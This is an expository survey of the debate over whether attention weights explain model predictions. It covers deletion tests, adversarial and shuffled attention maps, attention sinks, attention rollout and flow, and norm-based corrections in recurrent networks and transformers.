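Serrano and Smith set a lower standard, asking only whether a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, regardless of which words contributed to that vector. To test this, they set a weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that they again added up to 1, and reran the final layer. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, removing the largest leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Without this renormalisation, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

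Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, choosing among five or ten classes. Some models used attention twice, first to combine words into sentence vectors and then to combine those vectors, and Serrano and Smith tested only the second use. Other models had one attention layer over all the words of a document.

They first removed the item with the largest weight and compared the effect with that of removing another item at random. Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in the exceptions the two weights tended to be close. But even when the largest weight exceeded the other by 0.4, the difference in effect was often near zero.

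Decisions seldom changed. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences. In 8% to 12% of documents, removing the most attended sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not.

Redundant evidence probably explains part of this. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it. Removing one of them then doesn't change the classification, even though the model uses that sentence. So an unchanged decision after a deletion doesn't show that the model ignored the deleted input.

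Serrano and Smith dealt with this by removing items cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision changed, assuming that a good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one, one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and one based on the product of that gradient and the weight.

Removing inputs in order of attention often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them in random order, but removing them in order of gradient generally took fewer still. Sixteen models had an encoder that mixed information between neighbouring words or across the whole text before the final attention layer. In ten of them, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, gradients did better more often than attention did,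 by a ratio of at least 1.6 to 1. Redundancy alone cannot explain this, because the inputs were equally redundant whichever ranking was used.

The comparison favours gradients in one respect, because the gradient ranking starts with the items that most support the current decision. An attention weight has no sign, so a large one may belong to a sentence that counts against the decision, and removing that sentence would make the model more confident. Serrano and Smith note a related limitation, that large weights might identify the items that push most strongly towards any class, including ones the model didn't choose.

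The type of encoder also made a large difference here. In recurrent models with attention over all the words, researchers often had to remove a large share of the items before the decision changed. They had to remove far fewer in models whose encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and fewer still in models with no encoder, where attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's explanation that when an encoder mixes information from different words, the weight at a word's position no longer reflects that word alone.

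Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. The most attended item usually has more effect on the decision than a random one, and removing items in order of attention tends to change the decision with fewer removals than removing them at random. But an item with a large weight may have almost no effect, and the items a decision depends on may rank low. The weights are a rough guide to where to look, but one large weight is not enough to infer that its word was responsible for the answer.

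### Deletion and correlation tests on transformers

The worry about mixed states also applies to transformers, and researchers must decide how to combine the attention maps from different heads. Many average the weights over all heads and layers.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) did this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, removed the others and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attended tokens beat, so chance would give 50%.

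Keeping only some tokens partly avoids the problem of redundancy, since any one of several sufficient clues can preserve the answer. Redundancy also makes random sets of tokens more likely to preserve the answer, so they are harder to beat. Comparing against random sets separates the effect of losing important words from the general damage caused by removing most of a text.

Attention beat chance in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, with win rates from 44% to 95%. It also did better than gradients in 25 of the 28. Gradients fell below chance in half of the combinations, often because they ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. In these transformers, a low correlation between attention and this kind of gradient would therefore be weak evidence against attention. The finding strengthens the objection that gradients are not a ground truth, but it doesn't overturn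 the 2019 results, which came from other networks and different gradient calculations.

The results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the tokens. Deleting tokens leaves a fragment, so they also tried substituting tokens from other texts, which preserves the length but may introduce misleading content. For Llama 3.2 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, it was about 77% with either method. The conclusion is much safer when the two methods agree, which a deletion test alone can't show.

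Averaging over heads may hide useful information. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, ablated parts of the text given to a language model and measured how far the probability of its response fell. Attention averaged over heads predicted these effects quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, although earlier work had found it accurate for some other models. In one example, the model was asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football report. It answered 21 yards and listed all three of his field goals. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, but one head in layer 19 put large weights on the three distances, 27, 21 and 25.

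The researchers therefore learned how far to rely on each head. Their score for a piece of text s is

score(s) = sum over heads h of θ_h · (attention that head h puts on s)

The researchers fitted the coefficients θ_h to the measured effects of random ablations, using 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each. On new texts, the scores performed about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for each text, including when the pieces of text were parts of a reasoning model's own chain of thought. Attention weights evidently contain information about which inputs matter. But the researchers needed 64,000 ablated runs to learn which heads to rely on, and a person looking at a single attention map has no such calibration.

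In other tests, unadjusted attention weights did worse than the alternatives. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by four measures in four language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer. A good measure should select tokens whose removal makes the model much worse at predicting text. The unadjusted attention weight came last, behind three measures that also use the size, and in one case the direction, of the value vectors, even though the researchers had excluded certain tokens that attract large weights and carry little meaning. This result is consistent with Basu and Chakraborty's, because a measure can come last of four and still beat chance.

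The result is similar for images. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a test in which researchers deleted parts of an image and tracked a model's confidence in its own answer. A lower score means that confidence collapsed sooner. With up to 30% of the image deleted, the score was 0.72 when they chose the parts by the model's raw attention and 0.59 when they chose them by where people had looked. Human gaze therefore predicted which parts of the image the model's answer depended on better than the model's attention did.

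The mismatch can also arise when attention weights apply to the outputs of earlier layers instead of words, as in the transformer variant examined in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026). In the parts of the network that process each position separately, the current block of layers received 60% of the weight on average, and removing its contribution lowered the log probability of the answer by 1.25. The original token vectors received less than half as much weight, but removing them lowered the log probability by 6.38.

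Redundancy remains a difficulty in transformers, and it affects whole heads as well as words. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examines Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. The researchers ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention maps matched known relations between genes. They then made the top five or ten heads give every position the same weight. The model still predicted the effects of disturbing a gene as accurately as before. The researchers conclude that the relevant information is spread across the network. If so, the altered heads may still have contributed something that other components could also supply.

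## Does a different map with the same output refute the first?

Geneformer's predictions stayed the same when researchers made some of its attention maps uniform. Jain and Wallace had already built an argument on a similar observation in 2019. They argued that if a model's output stays the same when its attention map is replaced with a very different one, the output did not require the original map, so that map cannot be the reason for it. This assumes that explanations are exclusive, so that if one map explains the output, a very different map should not lead to the same output.

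Jain and Wallace's main example is a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". A recurrent classifier gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the attention map highlights "waste". They constructed another map that highlights "was", without changing the rest of the network, and the output was still 0.01. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either map as the explanation is misleading.

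### Shuffled and adversarial maps

The classifier predicts from the weighted average of its hidden states. Jain and Wallace kept these states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text, and measured how far the output moved. Their measure was total variation distance:

TVD = ½ · sum over classes i of |p_i − q_i|

Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities of class i before and after the change. With two classes, the distance is the change in the probability of either class. For the film review, the median change over the shuffles was 0.006. Many other texts also had a small median change, even when one word had held a large share of the weight before the shuffles.

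Jain and Wallace then searched for what they call adversarial attention, a map that differs as much as possible from the original while barely changing the output. They allowed a total variation distance of 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. To compare an original map α with an alternative β, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

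JSD = ½ · sum over t of α_t · ln(α_t / m_t) + ½ · sum over t of β_t · ln(β_t / m_t)

where m_t is the average of α_t and β_t. The divergence is 0 for identical maps and reaches its maximum, ln 2 or about 0.69, when no word has weight in both. If one map gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other swaps them, the divergence is 0.37.

For many texts, the search found maps whose difference from the original was close to the maximum. This was only slightly harder when the original map concentrated its weight on one word. The main exception was again the diabetes task. When the model classed a patient as diabetic, the search found no very different map that preserved the output.

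The final layer's arithmetic explains why alternatives are so easy to find. In a two-class model, this layer in effect assigns each hidden state a score s_t, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores:

prediction = σ(sum over t of α_t · s_t)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Suppose that three words have scores of −6, −4 and −2. A map that puts all its weight on the second word gives an average of −4. So does a map that splits its weight equally between the first and third. Both produce a probability of 0.018, although the divergence between the maps is as large as it can be.

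Film reviews in the IMDb dataset average 179 words. To reproduce a prediction exactly, 179 non-negative weights need only add up to 1 and give the right average score. Confident predictions leave even more freedom. A prediction of 0.01 may rise to 0.02 within the permitted change, so any map with an average score below about −3.9 will do.

In a long text with evidence spread over many words, we should therefore expect the search for an alternative map to succeed whether or not the learned weights matter. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so finding such a map is only weak evidence about the original. A failed search, as with diabetic patients, is more informative because it suggests that the prediction depends on a few hidden states that no combination of the others can replace.

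The shuffling result needs a different explanation, because nobody selected the shuffled maps for preserving the output. If most shuffles hardly change the output, the hidden states are probably close to interchangeable for the final layer. Bibal and colleagues describe later work that supports this. Tutek and Šnajder found that all the words in a text had roughly the same influence on the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling on other recurrent models and also saw little change. They then altered the models to make their hidden states differ more. The resulting attention weights gave explanations that were more faithful and that people found more plausible.

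The distance between two attention maps also ignores which word is at each position. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) retells an example by Jain and Wallace in which a model reads one sentence saying that John travelled to the garden and another saying that Sandra did, and then has to say where Sandra is. The model's largest weight is on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. An adversarial map moves that weight to "garden" in John's sentence, and the output hardly changes. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps is large, but both put the most weight on the word "garden". The answer would probably have changed if the second map had highlighted "travelled" instead.

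### Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, first object to the argument from alternative maps on the grounds that a trained network's attention weights are not arbitrary. One component computes them from the hidden states, and it was trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and inserted their own weights. They also searched for alternative maps separately for each text, so they never showed that any single model could produce all of them.

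Jain and Wallace concede part of this, noting that the network's own attention component might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Ju and colleagues go further in a 2021 paper quoted by Bibal and colleagues, saying that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model" and that the manipulation is therefore meaningless. This seems too strong, because inserting weights by hand is a reasonable way to find out how the final layer responds to them, and Serrano and Smith's deletions relied on the same kind of change. But the experiment cannot show that a model that had learned to attend to "was" would classify reviews equally well.

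Bibal and colleagues summarise a related philosophical objection by Grimsley and colleagues that would rule out the whole approach. It holds that a causal explanation requires changing one factor in isolation, which is impossible for attention because its link to the output cannot be separated from the rest of the model. For these classifiers, however, Jain and Wallace did change the attention weights while holding every hidden state fixed. The weighted average also changed, but an intervention is supposed to affect what comes after it. The objection has more force against claims about the intact network, where the attention weights never vary independently of the hidden states.

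Wiegreffe and Pinter also reject the idea that an explanation must be exclusive. They hold that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. This seems logically right. If a match starts a fire, the match is the cause even if a lighter would also have started it. Similarly, the classifier's weighted average may have drawn mostly on the hidden state at "waste", even if drawing on the one at "was" would have given the same result.

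But people who look at an attention map usually want to know why the model relied on these words rather than others. Jain and Wallace had already argued that if several explanations are plausible, a model should highlight all of them. Jain also replied to Wiegreffe and Pinter in a blog post, which he and Wiegreffe later summarised in the talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023). He agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. He also agreed that researchers should study the component that computes the weights, but asked why, in that case, papers show heat-maps for a handful of examples.

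Whether exclusivity matters also depends on the kind of explanation. Two different maps can both be plausible, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say only human judges can settle whether they are. For faithful explanations, they accept that it is reasonable to ask whether a model can produce several very different maps for the same prediction. If it can, they say, attention analysis does not reveal how the model gets from its inputs to its output. They therefore kept the question but designed experiments they considered fairer.

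### Four tests of attention weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter run their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks, with the same kind of recurrent network. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if a model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) first checked whether each task needed learned attention by training a version of the network that gave every word the same weight.

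| Task | F1 with learned weights | F1 with uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

With uniform attention weights, the diabetes model's score fell by 0.069 and the AG News model's by only 0.004. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news tasks from their other tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the short film reviews as a borderline case. In their view, alternative maps for the news tasks are not evidence against attention as explanation, because those tasks are unsuitable for testing it.

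This is a fair criticism of the original choice of tasks, but it also supports Jain and Wallace's practical warning. A news classifier with an attention layer produces a map even if the task did not require learned attention weights, and a reader can't tell this from the map. The test is also indirect, because a network trained with uniform weights can adapt its other layers to them. Its success therefore does not show that the original network did not use its learned weights.

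In a second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how much attention maps vary in ordinary training. They trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameter values, and compared their maps with those of the original model. The maps were stable for the short film reviews but differed a good deal from one seed to the next for patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace's distant adversarial maps for those patients are therefore less striking.

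Jain and Wiegreffe also note that on some tasks attention weights vary enough between seeds to suggest that they are poorly suited to faithful explanation. But an explanation is faithful to a particular model. Two trained networks may solve the same task in different ways, and each may have a map that describes it correctly. The variation is a much bigger problem for someone who takes one model's map as evidence about the task itself, for example about which words in a discharge summary indicate diabetes.

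In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter replaced the search for individual maps with a search for an entire model. They trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the first one's, using the loss

loss = TVD(new output, original output) − λ · KL(new map ‖ original map)

Training minimizes the loss. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which the Jensen-Shannon divergence is based, and λ sets how much weight the difference between maps has in the loss. Unlike the hand-made maps, the new ones come from a trained attention component that has to use the same parameters for every text.

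This made the search harder, but Wiegreffe and Pinter still found adversarial models on the four remaining tasks. The average divergences were between 0.41 and 0.51, more than swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would produce. F1 scores were about the same as the original models', at 0.775 for diabetes, 0.942 for anaemia, 0.823 for short reviews and 0.906 for long reviews. With a larger λ, the divergence for long reviews rose to 0.615 and F1 was still 0.905. For diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646.

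Jain and Wallace's method nevertheless exaggerates how much the attention weights can change without changing the output. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", their method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights are easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, though less so than the earlier experiment suggested.

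A trained adversary is better evidence than a hand-made map that a model could work with different attention. It is weaker evidence against the original model's map, because the adversary is a different network and may compute its answer differently, as two sorting programs can. Each map could then be faithful to its own model. The adversary does show that models can make the same predictions with different attention maps, so a model's good performance does not establish that its map is faithful.

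Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful outside the network that learned them. They trained a simple model that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average of the results. They compared uniform weights, weights the simple model learned itself, weights taken from the original recurrent network and weights taken from the trained adversary.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
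|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every task, the recurrent network's weights worked better than those the simple model learned for itself. The adversary's weights did much worse on three tasks, and for both kinds of film review they were worse than uniform weights. Anaemia is the exception. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the many positive cases in that dataset, which tend to contain a few telling words that an adversary cannot easily avoid. The adversary's maps also stayed closer to the originals for anaemia than for the other tasks.

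These results show that learned attention weights are not arbitrary. The weights contain information about which words help with the task, and a model that sees each word in isolation can use that information. The results do not establish that the weights are faithful, because a map can highlight words that are useful for the task without showing how the recurrent network reached a particular prediction.

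The adversary probably failed here for the same reason it succeeded in the previous test. A recurrent encoder mixes information from different words, so the network can attend to "was", use information from "waste" and still classify the review correctly. The simple model can use only the word "was". If this explanation is right, the adversary's maps would mislead anyone who read them as showing which words mattered, even though the network had computed them in the normal way.

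### What survives on each side

Jain and Wallace's alternative maps are not enough to support their broad conclusion that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations. Such maps are easy to construct when evidence is spread over many words, and the original map can still correctly describe where the weighted average came from. In the same experiments, changing the weights sometimes changed the prediction, as it did for diabetic patients.

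Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed less than their title might suggest. They confirmed that adversarial maps exist for some classification tasks, and said this should give pause to anyone seeking the one true, faithful account of how a model links its input to its output from attention. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), a later article for general readers, they said that alternative maps are not necessarily as common as others have claimed, and that how well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset.

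Other work supports the view that whether attention explains a model's reasoning depends on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that attention in a model that classifies a single text works like a simple gate, so its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. When a model compared two texts or translated one, altering the learned weights made it perform considerably worse. The dispute centred on classifying film reviews and news stories, which was thus among the least favourable cases for attention. Models can also be trained so that their attention maps hide what they rely on, and a map that explains one model's reasoning need not explain another's.

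By 2023 the two sides had moved much closer. Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in recurrent networks can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions. They had also worked on a system that avoids much of the problem by using attention to select part of the text, then classifying from that part alone. The words left out cannot directly influence the final classification, but the selection doesn't show how the classifier uses the words it receives.

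They also pointed out that the original setting has little in common with a transformer. In their example, a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads each computes about 160,000 separate sets of attention weights for a text of 100 tokens. They consider attention no longer very useful for explaining individual answers on current tasks, but still important for understanding how transformers work in general.

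Researchers still discuss the shuffling objection in relation to transformers. *There is More to Attention* (2025) cites it as a reason to doubt attention maps in image models, then proposes a statistical filter that combines maps from several layers and is meant to make them both faithful and plausible. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the attention weights in small language models directly by adding a constant, before the softmax, to the scores of function words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "of" and commas. In two of the models, they confirmed that these tokens then received 16% and 24% more attention over short distances.

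The change had no clear effect on the behaviour of GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, and may have harmed the larger one. In a fourth model, OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses were roughly equal. Yet replacing function words in the input had sometimes made predictions worse, particularly in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words contribute through the information in their hidden states rather than the amount of attention they receive.

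This extends the dispute to models that generate text, but it's weak evidence about any particular map. The intervention altered every head in the same way and was much gentler than a random shuffle. Two of the models had only two runs each, and Dangal and Shakya did not verify the increase in attention at the longer distances where they report no effect. An attention weight could still matter a lot in one head on one input.

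### Whether the maps help people

Even if an attention map were faithful, it might not help the person looking at it. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. They saw photographs of birds and a neural network's predictions. Five groups also saw heat-maps of the image regions that supposedly mattered, with a different method used for each group. Three groups received other kinds of explanation, such as how the picture would have to change for the network to answer differently. A ninth group received no explanation.

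Participants then had to judge which images the network would classify correctly. The heat-map groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations, while two of the other three kinds of explanation did help. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the heat-maps between 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. Heat-maps also didn't help people tell which of three networks was the most reliable.

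Despite the paper's title, none of these heat-maps showed attention weights. Akula and Zhu used "attention" to mean any picture of important image regions, and their network, VGG-16, has no attention layer of the kind in the 2019 dispute. The study also had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It is best read as early evidence that highlighting parts of an input may not help people predict a model's mistakes.

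The studies that used real attention weights mostly measured whether people found the highlighted words sensible. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues asked judges whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to a model's prediction, and the judges agreed closely with one another. Mohankumar and colleagues found less sensible maps in ordinary recurrent models, which gave punctuation marks a substantial share of the attention on several datasets. A commonly cited remedy is to train a model's attention to match words people marked as important. Strout and colleagues found that users accepted the resulting explanations more readily and that the model's performance could also improve, but greater acceptance does not show that the maps became more faithful.

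## Why can a large weight mean little in a transformer?

The dispute that began in 2019 was about classifiers with a single attention layer. Transformers have many layers and heads, and for at least six structural reasons, a large weight in one head may be poor evidence of what produced the output. Researchers have proposed a correction for each, but some help much more than others.

### A weight ignores what it multiplies

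A head multiplies each weight by a value vector before adding up the results, so a position's contribution depends on both. Suppose we rate each value vector by how much it would raise an answer's score at a weight of 1. One position has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector rated 0.1, so it contributes 0.09. Another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector rated 5, so it contributes 0.5. In an attention map, the first position looks nine times as important as the second, although the second contributes more than five times as much.

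Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each position adds to the head's output:

contribution of position j to position i = ‖a_ij · f(x_j)‖

Here x_j is the vector that the layer receives at position j, and f converts it into a value vector and applies the output matrix W_O. The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of the vector inside them.

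Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT's input has a separator marker after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues had already found that the separators receive very large weights, and that changing these weights does not affect BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors these weights multiply, f(x), are short. For separators, the rank correlation between a weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

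BERT also gives common words less influence, which its attention maps don't show. More frequent words tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency.

The correction is modest for most words. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, although in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. In BERT, the correction helps mainly by removing the false impression that separators and punctuation marks matter a lot. In a translation model, the lengths also matched German words to their English counterparts more accurately than the weights did.

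But a vector's length doesn't measure its direction. A long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, or another long vector may cancel it out. If the value worth 5 in the example were worth −5, its length would be the same.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are attention sinks, positions that receive a large share of the attention although they seem to carry little meaning. In models that write text from left to right, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

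Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the attention heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token in three Llama 3.1 models. These made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Most attention maps from the largest model would therefore show little except a strong column for the first token.

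A common explanation is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head has to distribute its weight even when no position is relevant. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sink as a reservoir for the excess. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the beginning marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the example, so it writes almost nothing to the residual stream. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves that a head with nearly all its weight on one position can have an output close to zero only if that position's value vector is also close to zero, because the other positions have too little weight to cancel it.

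Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable on one simple task. The input has a beginning marker, one trigger token and other tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of all the tokens so far, except the marker, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a one-layer model puts substantial weight on the content tokens at positions where it should output zero. The value vectors of those tokens must then be close to zero. But a token's value vector is the same at every position that attends to it, so the model could not compute the correct average at the trigger. Only the beginning marker can receive the weight without causing this problem, because it is not part of the average. As the model's error approaches zero, the marker's weight must therefore approach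 1 at every position except the trigger.

For models with several layers, the result guarantees a sink only in some layer, at some position. Ran-Milo also shows that attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the task with no sink at all. Results from larger models are consistent with this. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can shrink a head's output directly, and models trained with it on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink.

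Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep a deep network from mixing its tokens too much. They changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the beginning marker. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with texts of 128 tokens but became much more common with longer texts, as the argument predicts.

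In a model trained with the marker always in first position, removing the marker eliminated the sink and raised prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the trained model relied on the marker, but not that it had to develop a sink. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) argues that training with softmax itself tends to push weights towards extremes, which can produce sinks whether or not they are useful. Even a sink that a model needs may not show which part of the text the answer depends on.

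Two papers also propose reasons why the first token becomes the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), some tokens develop extremely large activations, which the network's normalisation step then turns into nearly constant vectors. A head can therefore pick out these tokens easily, whatever the text.

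Some sinks do affect a head's output, however. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in one group of models that take both images and text, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but accounted for 3% to 16% of the length of the head's output. Removing them barely changed the output's direction. But in some layers of Gemma-4, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction greatly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the value vectors of sinks tend to point against those of meaningful tokens, so a sink may suppress weak contributions as well as absorb spare weight. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the main dimensions of the sinks' keys made two models worse at answering questions about video and sound.

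Correcting for the sink by leaving it out of the map and rescaling the remaining weights can make a small weight look important. Suppose a head puts 0.95 of its weight on the sink, 0.04 on "rook" and 0.01 on everything else. Without the sink, "rook" appears to receive 80% of the attention, although the head may have been almost inactive. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector is safer, because it keeps the small weight on "rook" small and reveals the unusual sinks with long vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats only sinks with long value vectors as computationally active.

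### Tokens mix from layer to layer

After the first layer, the vector at a position also holds information from other tokens. The residual stream, meanwhile, carries each position's earlier contents past the attention layer unchanged, and an attention map doesn't show this either. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace weights back to the original tokens. Both begin by averaging each map W with the identity matrix I, a table in which every position gives itself a weight of 1:

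A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

The identity matrix stands in for what the residual stream carries forward. Attention rollout then multiplies the adjusted maps of successive layers:

rollout = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

For example, suppose a transformer has two tokens and two layers, and the first position attends only to itself. In layer 1, the second position gives a weight of 0.8 to the first position and 0.2 to itself. In layer 2, it gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to itself. From the layer 2 weights alone, the first token seems hardly to matter. After averaging with the identity matrix, the second position's weights are 0.4 and 0.6 in layer 1, and 0.05 and 0.95 in layer 2. Rollout then gives the first token 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 and the second 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Most of the first token's share, 0.38 of the 0.43, reached the second position in layer 1 and was carried through layer 2.

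Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and an algorithm finds the largest total flow to each token. In the example, the first token gets 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45 and the second gets 0.6. The algorithm computes each flow separately, so the flows need not add up to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the verb has to agree with "key". They replaced each word in turn with a neutral token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. In the first layer, it was 0.69 for raw attention and 0.32 for the other two. This fits the explanation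 that raw attention is less informative in later layers because earlier layers have already mixed information from different words.

These gains have not carried over to larger models. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients in DistilBERT, a compressed BERT that classified film reviews, and no method's correlation exceeded 0.14. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of 0.08 and 0.04 between rollout and the effects of deleting words, for BERT on two sets of film reviews. The original test was unusually favourable because one noun in the sentence normally determines the answer.

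Both methods make strong assumptions. They ignore the value vectors and the layers that process each position separately, and the versions Abnar and Zuidema tested also average over heads. The original version of rollout includes residual connections, contrary to what You et al. say, but it approximates them crudely by giving the residual stream a fixed share of one half. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses rollout only to describe how information would spread through attention, without claiming to track the actual hidden states.

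Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that both methods favour early tokens in models that write text from left to right, because every later position can attend to them. Sinks probably make this worse, since rollout counts the first token's full weight even when its value vector is close to zero. *AtMan* (2023) reports that flow required too much computation for large language models. The computation grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. Rollout, adapted to such a model, had an average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method.

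### A weight has no sign

Softmax weights are always positive, but an attended position can lower the answer's score, so a large weight doesn't show whether the position supports the answer. Some heads in language models attend to the right name and reduce its score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that attention rollout has the same limitation, since it does not depend on which class the model predicts.

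One correction is to multiply each weight by a gradient:

score = a_ij · (∂y / ∂a_ij)

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score y changes as the weight increases. In the example with values worth 0.1 and 5, the gradients are those values, and multiplying them by the weights gives exactly the contributions of 0.09 and 0.5. If the second value were −5, its product would be −0.5, so this measure includes the sign, which a vector's length leaves out.

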